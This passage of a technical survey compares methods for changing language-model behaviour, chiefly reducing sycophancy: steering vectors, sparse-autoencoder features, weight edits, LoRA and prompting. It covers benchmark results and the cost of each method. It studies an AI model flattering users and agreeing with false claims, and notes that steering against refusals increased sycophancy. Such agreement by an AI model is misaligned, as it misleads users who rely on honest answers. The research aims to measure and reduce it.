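The researchers tested this on resistance to jailbreaks, preference for truthful answers and length of reasoning, with two models for each. They measured capability on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions for the first two goals, and on mathematics, science and programming for the third. At the same level of capability, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. CAA came close only on the safety of Mistral-7B. The best edits for safety and truthfulness changed a few attention heads, while those for reasoning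 length changed MLP neurons across many layers.

These comparisons address capability more directly than the sycophancy experiments do, because they show how much capability the model loses with each method for a given effect. But Steer2Edit had three settings to tune for each goal, so it had more chances to find a good combination than a steering method with one adjustable strength.

Sun and colleagues did not test sycophancy, and their result on truthfulness is a poor substitute because it measures whether a model prefers a true answer to a false one without pressure from a user. Genadi and colleagues found that steering for truthfulness hardly affected how often Gemma abandoned correct answers. A Steer2Edit edit against sycophancy would also inherit any fault in its steering vector. If that vector opposes sycophantic and factual agreement equally, as Buchan's did, scaling a component's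 output along it will weaken both. An equivalent of the check Sun and colleagues made for safety, which was whether the edited model refused harmless requests, would be to test whether a model edited against sycophancy rejected correct claims.

### The risks of a permanent change

A developer can't switch an edit off for a single request once it is part of the model's weights. If an edit against sycophancy makes the model argumentative in role-play, it does so for everyone who uses the model that way. The developer can subtract the edit, but this restores the old behaviour for everyone. Keeping ΔW separate and adding its effect only to selected requests would solve the problem, but the edit would then need special code when the model runs, just as steering does.

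Standard tests may also not reveal damage that affects every user. When Shihab and colleagues deleted the top singular directions from the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B, the model lost 17.2 points in mathematics. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 0.14, compared with 0.05 for random edits, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the loss. Deleting directions from the attention heads did uneven damage. Accuracy on a test of keeping track of who or what a text refers to fell from 73.6% to 61.8%, while instruction-following fell only from 71.4% to 67.9%.

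The specificity tests used for editing facts can miss damage in a similar way. One common test asks about a randomly chosen unrelated fact. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on this test before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits by seven different methods. When they asked about subjects similar to the edited one instead, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 37.9% with one of those methods and to 30.9% with another.

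The choice of accuracy measure can change a model's specificity score even before any edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports two accuracy measures for an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a specificity dataset. On one half of the data, the model scored 35.7% by one measure and 97.6% by the other. On the other half, it scored 0.0% and 81.2%. A low specificity score is therefore hard to attribute to an edit without the original model's score on the same measure.

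How long an edit lasts is also uncertain. Further training can change the same matrices, and neither ROME's formula nor Noël's compression protects the edit from this. Later edits can undo earlier ones, as MEMIT's loss of earlier facts shows, but ordinary fine-tuning may have a different effect. The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, whose edits withstood retraining better at some locations than at others. O'Brien and colleagues measured sycophancy only after their own training and did not fine-tune the models again for another purpose. A developer who keeps training an edited model would need to retest it for sycophancy and side effects after each round.

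## Benchmarks that compare the methods directly

When researchers test several methods on the same models and inputs, a well-written prompt usually gives the best balance between the intended change and the side effects. Some trained forms of steering have a stronger effect than prompting but do more damage, while mean-difference vectors and single SAE features perform much worse. The benchmarks mostly test whether a method can add a topic to a reply, so they don't establish which method works best against sycophancy. They also leave out targeted weight edits such as ROME.

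### AxBench

Later comparisons often build on *AxBench* (2025), in which Wu, Arora and colleagues tested steering, SAE features, fine-tuning and prompting on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its 500 concepts come from the labels of SAE features. For each concept, the researchers drew ten ordinary instructions, such as "Please tell me the history of Walt Disney", from a public collection. They had the model answer them while a method pushed it to bring in the concept. They used five of the instructions to choose the best steering strength and the other five to score it.

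A language model judges each reply on the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and gives 0, 1 or 2 for each. The total is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The total is the harmonic mean of the judge's scores for concept, fluency and relevance, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a "China" feature in Gemma and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge gave this reply 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for relevance, so its total was 0, where an ordinary average would have been 1. With an "Alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking. That reply scored 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 1.5.

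The average scores across both models were:

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trained changes to weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

ReFT-r1 uses labelled examples to train one direction for each concept, both to detect the concept in a text and to make the model write about it when added to the activations. Each direction is still a steering vector, but unlike a mean-difference vector, it is trained by gradient descent, partly for its effect on the output.

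A low average can come from a few good replies among many failures. An SAE feature that scored 1.5 on 11% of replies and 0 on the rest would average 0.165.

Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept in text. This did not improve steering, and the average score was 0.157. The result fits Arad and colleagues' later distinction between features that respond to a pattern and features that change what the model writes.

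An earlier comparison, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), found a similar result. It tested whether each method could make a model mention simple topics in replies to 210 open-ended prompts, using four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3-8B. The best internal method raised the score of a chosen word and used the logit lens to convert that change back into activations. It did better than SAE features and probes, but all these methods performed worse than prompting and could make the text less coherent. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its models are old and later benchmarks cover far more concepts and methods.

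### Better labels for SAE features

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs because many of its feature labels were poor. They replaced the labels, which a language model had written, with the tags that users put on their posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and found the tags that this share predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

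They then clamped these features in Gemma-2-9B, choosing a strength for each separately. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, but prompting still scored higher. With Llama-3.1-8B and a different set of SAEs, they did not manage to steer the model well.

The separate strengths probably don't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench applied one strength to all features, but AxBench describes choosing a strength for each concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the old labels, the scores were about as low as AxBench had reported. The choice of features and labels is a more likely cause. Features that passed the new selection steered better than random ones even with the old labels.

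This choice also makes the comparison easier for SAEs, because it includes only concepts for which the researchers had found a good feature. Suppose SAEs score 0.6 on 50 concepts with good features and 0.15 on 950 others. Their average over all 1,000 is about 0.17, but a test of only the first 50 would give 0.6. A developer usually starts with a behaviour to change and can't swap it for one with a better feature.

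Another weakness of the comparison with LoRA is that Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts from their test of the SAE features. Prompting scored clearly higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's, perhaps because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. The experiment shows that some SAE features are much better controls than AxBench's average suggests, but it doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA on the same task.

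Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products. They describe it as "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and think it is more useful for checking whether a feature's label is correct.

### Counting more side effects

AxBench measures only two kinds of side effect, irrelevant replies and poor fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SteerScope that adds nine more: language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, precise instruction-following, resistance to jailbreaks, unnecessary refusals, two forms of social bias, and truthfulness. The paper tests 23 methods, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting, on the same two Gemma models.

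A-PSR, a recent steering method, beat prompting on AxBench's total score. It adds a trained direction at every layer, and a gate adjusts the strength at each token according to the activation there. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of a possible 2. But on either model, any steering method that had a stronger effect than the better kind of prompting also had larger side effects on average.

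The table shows part of this trade-off for Gemma-2-2B. All figures are changes from the unsteered model on scales of 0 to 2, and the last column averages the results for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A language model wrote the tailored prompt for each concept, while the fixed prompt uses the same wording every time.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost in other languages |
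|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

A-PSR gained about 0.36 points more on the concept than the tailored prompt and lost about 0.37 points more on relevance. A developer who needs a stronger effect than prompting can give might accept that trade-off. The mean-difference vector's trade-off is much worse, since it lost almost as much relevance as it gained on the concept. The table omits both SAE methods because they improved the AxBench-style total by less than 0.1.

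The fixed prompt had a weaker effect than the tailored prompt and reduced relevance nearly three times as much. It was worse than LoRA on the concept and no better on relevance. A steering method that outperforms a hastily written prompt may therefore still do worse than a good one.

Tests in one language can also miss damage in another. The mean-difference vector introduced the concept about as well in the other four languages as in English, but it reduced relevance more than twice as much there. Eleven of the 13 methods in this comparison reduced relevance more outside English.

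SteerScope's overall result depends on the average of eleven side effects, each rescaled to a common range and weighted equally. For A-PSR on Gemma-2-9B, this average was 0.12. A method that loses 0.12 on every measure would get the same average as one that loses 0.66 on two measures and nothing on the other nine, though the two would behave very differently. None of the measures involves a user who states an opinion or objects to an answer.

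### Spill-over into sycophancy

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy only as a side effect of steering for other purposes. They used five steering methods, including CAA, to change how often Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B refused requests, made things up or showed social bias. They then tested the models on 18 datasets to see what else had changed.

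Social behaviours were the most vulnerable, with a worst-case decline of 76%. This group includes sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. The clearest case was steering models to refuse less, which often made them more sycophantic. Average changes in reasoning stayed below 2%. A developer who steers a model for an unrelated purpose and checks only its reasoning could therefore miss a rise in sycophancy.

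The researchers summarise these unwanted changes in one number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all other tests)

The score is √(400/4), or 10, if one of four tests changes by 20 points and the other three stay the same, and it is also 10 if all four change by 10 points. Squaring removes the sign, so a welcome fall in sycophancy counts as much as an equal rise. The score shows that something has changed, but the developer has to look at the separate tests to find out what.

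In the standard setting, Siu and colleagues rejected any combination of layer and steering strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. They measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. When they removed this limit, steering against refusals and invented claims became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

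The benchmark also includes conditional steering, which applies the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts it was made for. For refusals, this was as effective as steering without the condition, and entanglement stayed close to its level in the standard setting. It worked less well for social bias, because those prompts looked too much like ordinary ones and the condition applied the vector when it shouldn't have. Sycophancy could pose a similar problem, since a condition that detects a user's opinion would apply the vector whether the user is right or wrong.

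### Setting methods to equal strength

A fair comparison also needs a rule for how strongly to apply each method, and the benchmarks use different rules. AxBench uses the strength with the best overall score for each concept. SteerScope varies the strength but applies each setting to all of a method's concepts, which may put a method at a disadvantage if its concepts need different strengths. SteeringSafety limits how much ordinary output can change. Bhalla and colleagues compared methods at strengths that changed the activations by the same relative distance.

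Methods can rank differently under these rules. Suppose vectors A and B have the same length. A reduces sycophancy by 3 points and accuracy by 1 point, while B reduces sycophancy by 5 points and accuracy by 2. B has the larger effect at equal length. But if effects grow in proportion to strength, scaling B down to 60% gives the same 3-point reduction in sycophancy as A and lowers accuracy by 1.2 points. A is therefore the better choice for a developer who needs only a 3-point reduction.

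In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the rule for matching the strengths of two interventions matters even when both use the same SAE features. They calculated the features' values with the SAE's own encoder and with a separate fitting procedure. They used each set of values to construct a change to the activations intended to switch the model's answer between "is" and "are". They then rescaled the fitted version to match the encoder's version, either in length or in its effect on the model's next-token probabilities (measured by KL divergence).

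The encoder's version switched Llama-3.1-8B's answer on 175 of 304 new inputs. At equal length, the fitted version failed to switch the answer on 11 of those inputs and switched it on one other. When the researchers instead matched the effect on the output, the two versions agreed on every input. For a choice between "himself" and "herself" in Gemma-2-2B, however, tested on 24 inputs, the two versions were closest when the researchers matched the length separately at each token.

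This result covers only grammar and doesn't compare SAEs with steering vectors, weight edits or prompts. Matching by output also requires the model's response to the prompt being tested, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a way to diagnose differences between interventions. The result is still a reason to doubt small gaps between methods in any benchmark that reports only one strength. Full curves, like those in SteerScope, show whether one method leads across the range of strengths or only at the one chosen.

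### Comparisons on sycophancy itself

AxBench, SteerScope and SteeringSafety don't include ROME-style edits or attempts to reduce sycophancy. AxBench and SteerScope include LoRA and full fine-tuning, but neither method is a targeted edit.

Other comparisons are narrower. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) tests four ways of making steering vectors on Anthropic's sets of behaviour questions. On corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), CAA produced the target answer 90% of the time, and the other three methods 62%, 68% and 82%. These results help a developer choose how to make a steering vector, but not whether to use steering or another family of methods.

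Benchmarks may also measure different things under the name "sycophancy". *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) evaluates steering against sycophancy partly with a 791-question version of TruthfulQA, in which each question offers a correct answer and a tempting false one. A model can do badly on these questions because it has learned a popular misconception, even when no user presses it to agree. Siu and colleagues use the same question set to measure factual misconceptions and a separate one to measure sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues' experiments on Gemma showed that improving a model on one does not necessarily improve it on the other.

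Smaller experiments have compared some of the methods on the same sycophancy test. Bohacek and colleagues compared clamped SAE features with a persona vector and prompts, and *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* compared weight changes with activation steering. Neither experiment compared clamped features with weight edits. The benchmarks don't make that comparison either, and they don't test causal tracing. To test causal tracing, researchers would have to apply the same intervention at locations chosen by tracing, at random and by trial and error, and then compare the results on sycophancy.

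A common test would also need a two-sided design like Buchan's, so that a method couldn't win simply by making a model disagree.

### Adding a topic and removing a habit

AxBench's ranking may not carry over to sycophancy, because adding a topic is a different task from removing a habit. A reply about naming a business would not normally mention dinosaurs, so steering towards that topic succeeds if dinosaurs appear, and the same steering can work for every user. To avoid sycophancy, a model has to respond differently depending on whether the user's claim is true. If AxBench had "disagreement" as a concept, a steered model could score a perfect 2 by fluently and relevantly contradicting every user, including those who were right.

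Prompting may also have a smaller lead on sycophancy. Gemma readily follows an instruction to mention baseball, but a direct instruction not to be sycophantic is a weak baseline, and Bhalla and Gligorić's more elaborate prompt did far better. A benchmark that used only the direct instruction would overstate how well every internal method compares with prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. That is a good reason not to treat AxBench as a test of whether SAE features capture real concepts. But a developer choosing a method has no reason to discount prompting's advantage, because the model they use will normally have been trained to follow instructions too.

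The scores also depend on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a feature labelled "cavalry" and asked for a clearer version of "The chicken is ready to eat". The reply began with a hungry horse, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 1 for fluency. The total is the harmonic mean of these scores, so a single mistaken 0 reduces it to 0. If the judge had given the reply 1 for the concept, the total would have been 1.

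These mistakes would affect the ranking only if the judge made them more often for some methods than for others. Steering could lose more points this way, because a prompted model usually names the concept while a steered one may use related words instead. In a small trial with Danish students, the students gave some higher scores than the language model did, though the researchers found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method. Sycophancy is even harder to judge, because the judge has to assess whether the user's claim is true and how much praise a poem or a piece of code deserves.

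### Steering as a form of adaptation

Most of these benchmarks measure a method's effect and its damage, but a developer has other reasons to prefer one method to another. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, propose treating steering as a form of model adaptation, alongside fine-tuning and prompting, and judging all three by the same eight criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning |
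|---|---|
| Reliability | The change is stable across repeated trials and similar inputs |
| Generalisation | It carries over to situations that were not in the training data |
| Specificity | It leaves unrelated behaviour alone |
| Compute efficiency | It needs little computation to prepare and run |
| Data efficiency | It works with few or noisy examples |
| Composability | Several changes work together without interfering |
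| Usability | People can easily apply it and check its effects |
| Reversibility | A developer can undo or adjust it without lasting effects |

They interpret earlier research as showing that steering is specific, efficient and easy to reverse, but offers weaker guarantees about the model's behaviour as a whole. They found too little evidence to rate its usability. They recommend full fine-tuning for broad and lasting changes, prompting for quick or exploratory ones, and steering for changes that are temporary or apply only in certain contexts. They ran no new experiments and call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive".

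Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering is specific, but their case is weak for sycophancy. They cite the original CAA experiments, in which the steered model kept its general knowledge. A knowledge test that doesn't involve a user can't detect the side effect Buchan found, a reluctance to confirm true claims. Ostermann and colleagues do list such side effects among the open problems, and they call for benchmarks that compare steering directly with prompting and fine-tuning.

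The paper also cites research on task vectors, which are changes to a model's weights, to support its claim that steering effects can be combined. Evidence that two weight changes add up doesn't show that two steering vectors will, and Hewitt's experiments include a counterexample.

Targeted weight edits don't fit the scheme. An edit like ROME's lasts as long as fine-tuning does, but it is meant to make one narrow change, as steering often is. A developer can also subtract the edit, so it is easier to undo than the paper's account of weight-based methods suggests.

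## What each method costs to prepare, run and maintain

Every method adds little arithmetic per token if implemented well, so the compute needed to run it is rarely a reason to choose one over another. More effort goes into training an SAE when no public one exists, searching for settings that work, checking for side effects, and repeating the work when the model changes. Customers who can reach a model only through an API (an interface for sending text and receiving replies) have far fewer options.

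### Cost per token

Gemma-2-9B, the example used here, has 42 layers, activations of 3,584 numbers and about 9.2 billion parameters. A transformer uses nearly every parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass (one run of the model over its input) takes about 18.4 billion operations per token, plus those needed to attend to earlier tokens.

If the developer has already multiplied a steering vector by α, adding it takes 3,584 additions, about 0.00002% of the computation in the forward pass. Adding an SAE feature's direction takes the same number of additions, because the SAE itself doesn't have to run.

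The compute needed for clamping depends on the implementation. Jørgensen and Hansen encode every token with the whole SAE and decode it twice. For an SAE with 131,072 features, the encoder takes 2 × 3,584 × 131,072 operations, or 5.1% of a forward pass. Each decoding takes as many operations with ordinary matrix multiplication, so the total is about 15%.

Most of that work is unnecessary, because clamping feature f amounts to adding (c − z_f)d_f, which requires computing only the feature's current value, z_f. As *AxBench* notes, a JumpReLU SAE can compute a feature's value from that feature's encoder weights alone. Reading and changing one feature then takes about 14,300 operations, or 0.00008% of a forward pass, and clamping 100 features takes 0.008%. A TopK SAE must still run its whole encoder, because a feature is active only if its value is among the k largest.

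*AxBench* also found that clamping a feature was less effective at introducing a topic than simple addition, with an average score of 0.088 against 0.165, so a developer who wants to turn a feature up may have no reason to clamp it. Turning a feature off, however, requires knowing its current value.

*On representation steering* (2025), a post by Zhengxuan Wu, a Stanford researcher who co-led AxBench, gives an overhead of 0.00019% for a steering vector in a 7-billion-parameter model. Both this overhead and the one for Gemma are negligible, but Wu's figure is about ten times higher, mainly because Wu's formula for the forward pass leaves out the MLPs and counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation.

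Wu's figures for the overhead of a 50-token prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens are inconsistent. The overhead is 0.0001% in the text, 0.008% in the table and 0.014% when calculated from the formula. The formula also appears to count only one attention head per layer. In Gemma-2-9B, each new token takes about 16,400 operations per layer to attend to one earlier token, or 690,000 across all 42 layers. A 100-token prompt therefore adds about 0.4% to the computation for each generated token, and a 400-token prompt adds about 1.5%. The model also has to process the prompt before it starts to reply.

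So a vector takes far less arithmetic than a prompt, but the saving is a fraction of one per cent. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) measured how long three models took to generate 12 tokens with and without a 16-token prefix. The times differed by less than 5%, which was no more than the variation between runs.

The amount of arithmetic is also an imperfect predictor of running time. When a GPU serves one user, it spends most of each step reading the model's weights from memory. Gemma-2-9B takes up 18.4 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and an Nvidia H100 needs about 5.5 milliseconds to read that much. Starting a separate operation to add a vector might take 5 microseconds, or 0.1% of that time. That percentage is thousands of times the vector's share of the arithmetic, but the delay is still too small for a user to notice.

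A weight edit saved into the model or a LoRA merged into its weights adds no computation per token. An unmerged LoRA of rank 8, applied to one matrix of about 3,584 by 3,584 in every layer, adds roughly 0.03%.

### Preparing vectors, adapters and edits

For each concept, *AxBench* used 144 training examples, which cost about $0.008 to generate with GPT-4o-mini. The examples averaged around 118 tokens, so computing a mean-difference vector required forward passes over about 17,000 tokens. One of the benchmark's settings trains a LoRA on the 72 positive examples for 24 epochs, or about 204,000 tokens. Both jobs are small for a modern GPU, although training also requires a backward pass, which at least doubles the computation per token.

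Good examples of sycophancy take more work to make than examples that mention baseball. Someone has to establish which claims are true, balance the answer letters and the users' opinions, and ideally include some users who are right. A language model can write the examples cheaply, but a person still has to check them.

Before the first edit, ROME and MEMIT need the matrix C, which summarises the keys in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues store C so that later edits to the same layer can reuse it. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) reports that computing C usually takes 44 million tokens and many hours. It finds that less than 0.4% of those tokens is enough for successful editing, which cuts the time to a few minutes.

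ROME has to invert C, so the sample must contain at least as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries, which is 14,336 in Gemma-2-9B. The matrix takes up about 0.8 GB per edited layer at 32-bit precision. The paper tested single edits and batches, but not long sequences of edits, and it didn't measure whether a smaller sample does more damage to the model's general abilities.

After that, each fact needs a short search for the new value v*. Suppose the search takes 20 steps on 50 prompts of 20 tokens. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the search is equivalent to running the model on 60,000 tokens, which should take seconds on a modern GPU. For an edit against sycophancy, the work depends on the method. Noël's compression needs only the matrix's singular values and directions, while Steer2Edit's preparation includes making a steering vector.

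### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes by far the most resources to prepare from scratch. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. They trained each SAE on the activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens. In total, they used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 took and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk.

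Google DeepMind (2024) described the same effort as about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B. Both comparisons work out to roughly 6 × 10²² operations.

A developer who wants to clamp one feature needs only one SAE. Lieberum and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,000 features on eight TPUv3 chips, processing each batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. Storing those activations for one place in Gemma-2-9B takes about 100 tebibytes, but the researchers found that keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

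A university group can train smaller SAEs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* trained 30 SAEs on Gemma-2-9B in about 60 hours with two A800 GPUs, or about two hours per SAE. Each run used about 0.5 billion tokens, compared with 8 billion for most of the larger Gemma Scope SAEs. All 30 SAEs fit in 13.2 GB.

Other people have already trained SAEs for some models. Delisle and Tan tested public SAEs from collections for Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-2. The largest collection is probably Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and training more than a trillion parameters. A developer whose model has no public SAE would have to train one before knowing whether it contains a useful sycophancy feature.

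### Counting the runs in a causal trace

The cost of causal tracing grows with the number of places a researcher tests. With Meng and colleagues' method, a ten-token prompt in a 42-layer model has 420 combinations of layer and token. If the researcher averages over ten samples of noise, the trace takes

1 clean run + 10 corrupted runs + 42 × 10 × 10 restored runs = 4,211 runs

This comes to about 42 million tokens for 1,000 facts, the size of Meng and colleagues' sample. ROME usually uses a similar number, 44 million, to compute C. Tracing MLP and attention outputs separately would roughly triple the tracing total.

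Longer prompts take much more compute because they add places to test and make every run longer. A sycophancy prompt with a user's biography might have 150 tokens. Patching every layer and token between two such prompts takes 6,300 runs of 150 tokens, which is 225 times as much compute as a ten-token prompt needs. Chen, Ying and colleagues avoided most of these runs by patching the residual stream only at the last token, which would take 42 runs per prompt in Gemma-2-9B. Testing its attention heads one by one would take 672 more runs.

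Attribution patching takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, however many places the researcher wants to score. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to four forward passes. Using integrated gradients with five intermediate points raises the total to about 17. Both methods produce a shortlist with little compute, but the researcher still has to check it by intervening on the model.

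Testing whether features influence a model's output can take far more compute than finding them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) looked for features that Gemma-2-2B used to plan words in advance. Attribution patching took 10 hours across all the prompts, while steering groups of features to test their influence took about 240 GPU-hours.

### Finding a strength and checking the side effects

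Searching for a good layer and strength can also take more computation than making the vector. Yang and colleagues use 450 pairs of answers, so making a vector for every layer takes 900 forward passes. Their search tries six strengths, with 300 questions for each combination of layer and strength. In a model with 42 layers, it would take 42 × 6 × 300 = 75,600 forward passes, 84 times as many.

Testing on free text becomes expensive with fewer settings, because the model has to write whole replies and a judge has to read them. For each steering method and concept, *AxBench* generated replies of up to 128 tokens to ten instructions at 14 strengths. Each reply received three scores, making 420 judgements. If a judgement takes 400 tokens to read and 100 to write, the judgements cost about 5 cents in total at the prices the researchers paid, which is six times the cost of the training examples.

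The number of test replies multiplies in the same way when choosing SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 replies per feature, 20 at each of 20 strengths, so testing their 50 best features for one forum took 20,000 replies. For most forums, they completed the whole experiment within 24 hours on a single H100 node.

Steering sycophancy needs more testing than steering topics, because the test must cover both users who are right and users who are wrong. Buchan's two-sided test takes 25 × 2 × 20 = 1,000 replies for every setting, so testing 14 strengths would take 14,000. A developer can save money by trying a few questions at every strength and running the full test on only the best two or three. The final choice also needs tests of general knowledge, long conversations and other languages.

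Prompts and LoRAs need the same final tests, but before that stage, each new LoRA setting takes more work to try. A developer can try a new prompt by editing the text, or a new steering strength by changing one number. Trying a new learning rate for a LoRA requires another training run, and AxBench's settings for Gemma-2-9B allowed 30 combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of epochs.

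Preparing a prompt can also take hours if it involves an automated search. For models edited with MEMIT, *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* searched for a 16-token prefix that would work across many questions. The search tested 256 candidates at every step and took 1.4 to 6.3 hours, including the time to make the edits.

### What a customer with only an API can use

A customer who can only send text to a model can prompt it and run the same behavioural tests as anyone else, including the two-sided test, which uses only the model's replies. If the provider sells fine-tuning, the customer can also train the model on examples, often without seeing the resulting weights.

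An API that returns only text gives no access to activations or weights, so it rules out steering, clamping, tracing and weight editing. A provider could offer steering as a service without releasing the weights, as Goodfire did with Auto Steer, but customers could use only the vectors or features that the service accepts. Otherwise, customers must switch to an open-weight model and either run it on their own hardware or rent a server that allows such changes.

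API customers usually pay for a prompt every time they send it. AxBench used GPT-4o-mini at a price of $0.15 per million input tokens. At that price, adding 100 tokens to each of a million requests costs $15.

The table brings together the costs for a model of Gemma-2-9B's size. The percentages compare the extra operations with one forward pass.

| Method | One-time preparation | Extra cost per token | Cost of testing | Access needed |
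|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Writing the prompt | 0.4% for 100 tokens | Replies for each wording | API |
| LoRA | About 204,000 training tokens for a simple concept | None if merged, about 0.03% if separate | A training run and replies for each setting | Weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Steering vector | 900 forward passes for 450 pairs | 0.00002% | 75,600 forward passes to compare layers and strengths | Activations |
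| SAE feature | None with a public SAE, otherwise about 24 hours on eight TPUv3 chips | 0.00002% to add, 0.00008% to clamp, at least 5% with the whole encoder | 400 replies per feature | Activations |
| Weight edit (ROME) | 176,000 to 44 million tokens of statistics, then seconds per fact | None | Replies for each version of the edit | Weights |
| Causal tracing | 4,211 runs per ten-token prompt, or about 4 with attribution patching | None | Interventions at the chosen places | Activations, and gradients for attribution patching |

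The testing column does not include the final check for side effects, which every method needs. At 1,000 replies per setting, the two-sided test alone could take more compute than making the vector.

### Serving users who need different settings

A developer may want to reduce a model's sycophancy when a user seeks medical advice, but not when the model is role-playing a character. Commercial services normally process many users' requests in one batch so that the GPU reads the weights once for all of them. The method must then apply a different change to each request without splitting the batch.

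Steering vectors are well suited to serving users with different settings in the same batch. One vector for Gemma-2-9B takes up about 7 KB at 16 bits, so 10,000 vectors fit in 72 MB. The software can put the users' vectors in a table, with each row matching one user's place in the batch, and add the whole table to the batch's activations. It can also clamp a different feature for each user if it stores that feature's encoder weights, direction and target value.

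A weight edit saved into the model applies to every user in a batch. Giving each user a separately edited model would take 18.4 GB per version. The two vectors behind a ROME edit take up only 36 KB, and a developer can store them separately and apply them like a very small LoRA. A rank-8 LoRA in every layer takes about 5 MB. These separate add-ons allow different settings for users in the same batch, but they add some computation for every token.

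Most serving software can already handle different prompts because they are part of the input. Prompts use extra memory while a conversation is active because the model stores numbers called keys and values for each token, which its attention heads read when processing later tokens. In Gemma-2-9B these take about 0.34 MB per token, so a 100-token prompt needs about 34 MB per conversation. If all users share the prompt, the software can store its keys and values once.

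If a developer changes a steering vector during a conversation, the stored keys and values for earlier tokens still reflect the old vector. The developer can recompute them, which takes time, or keep them and accept that the old vector will still have some influence on the conversation. If steering starts only when the model begins its reply, the software can still reuse the keys and values stored for the system prompt.

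Someone also has to write and maintain the code. *On representation steering* mentions that vectors and adapters require extra files and integration work, which prompting avoids. For a small team, a week of engineering may cost more than years of the extra computation that a 100-token prompt requires.

### Redoing the work after a model update

A steering vector usually can't be moved to a new model unchanged, because further training may change the directions that matter and the new model's activations may be a different size. The developer has to record the model's activations on the examples again, repeat the search over layers and strengths, and rerun the tests. The examples and tests can be reused, so they are worth keeping. A prompt can be moved unchanged, though it may not work as well on the new model.

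It may be possible to translate directions between models. *AxBench* trained directions for about 16,000 concepts on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, then learned a linear mapping plus a constant from one set to the other. On concepts not used to learn the mapping, directions moved from the smaller to the larger model scored 0.541 for steering, against 0.630 for directions trained on the larger model. Directions moved from the larger to the smaller model scored 0.444, against 0.509 for those trained on the smaller model. Translation could save work for someone who maintains thousands of directions, but for a single sycophancy vector, learning the mapping would take far more work than making the vector again.

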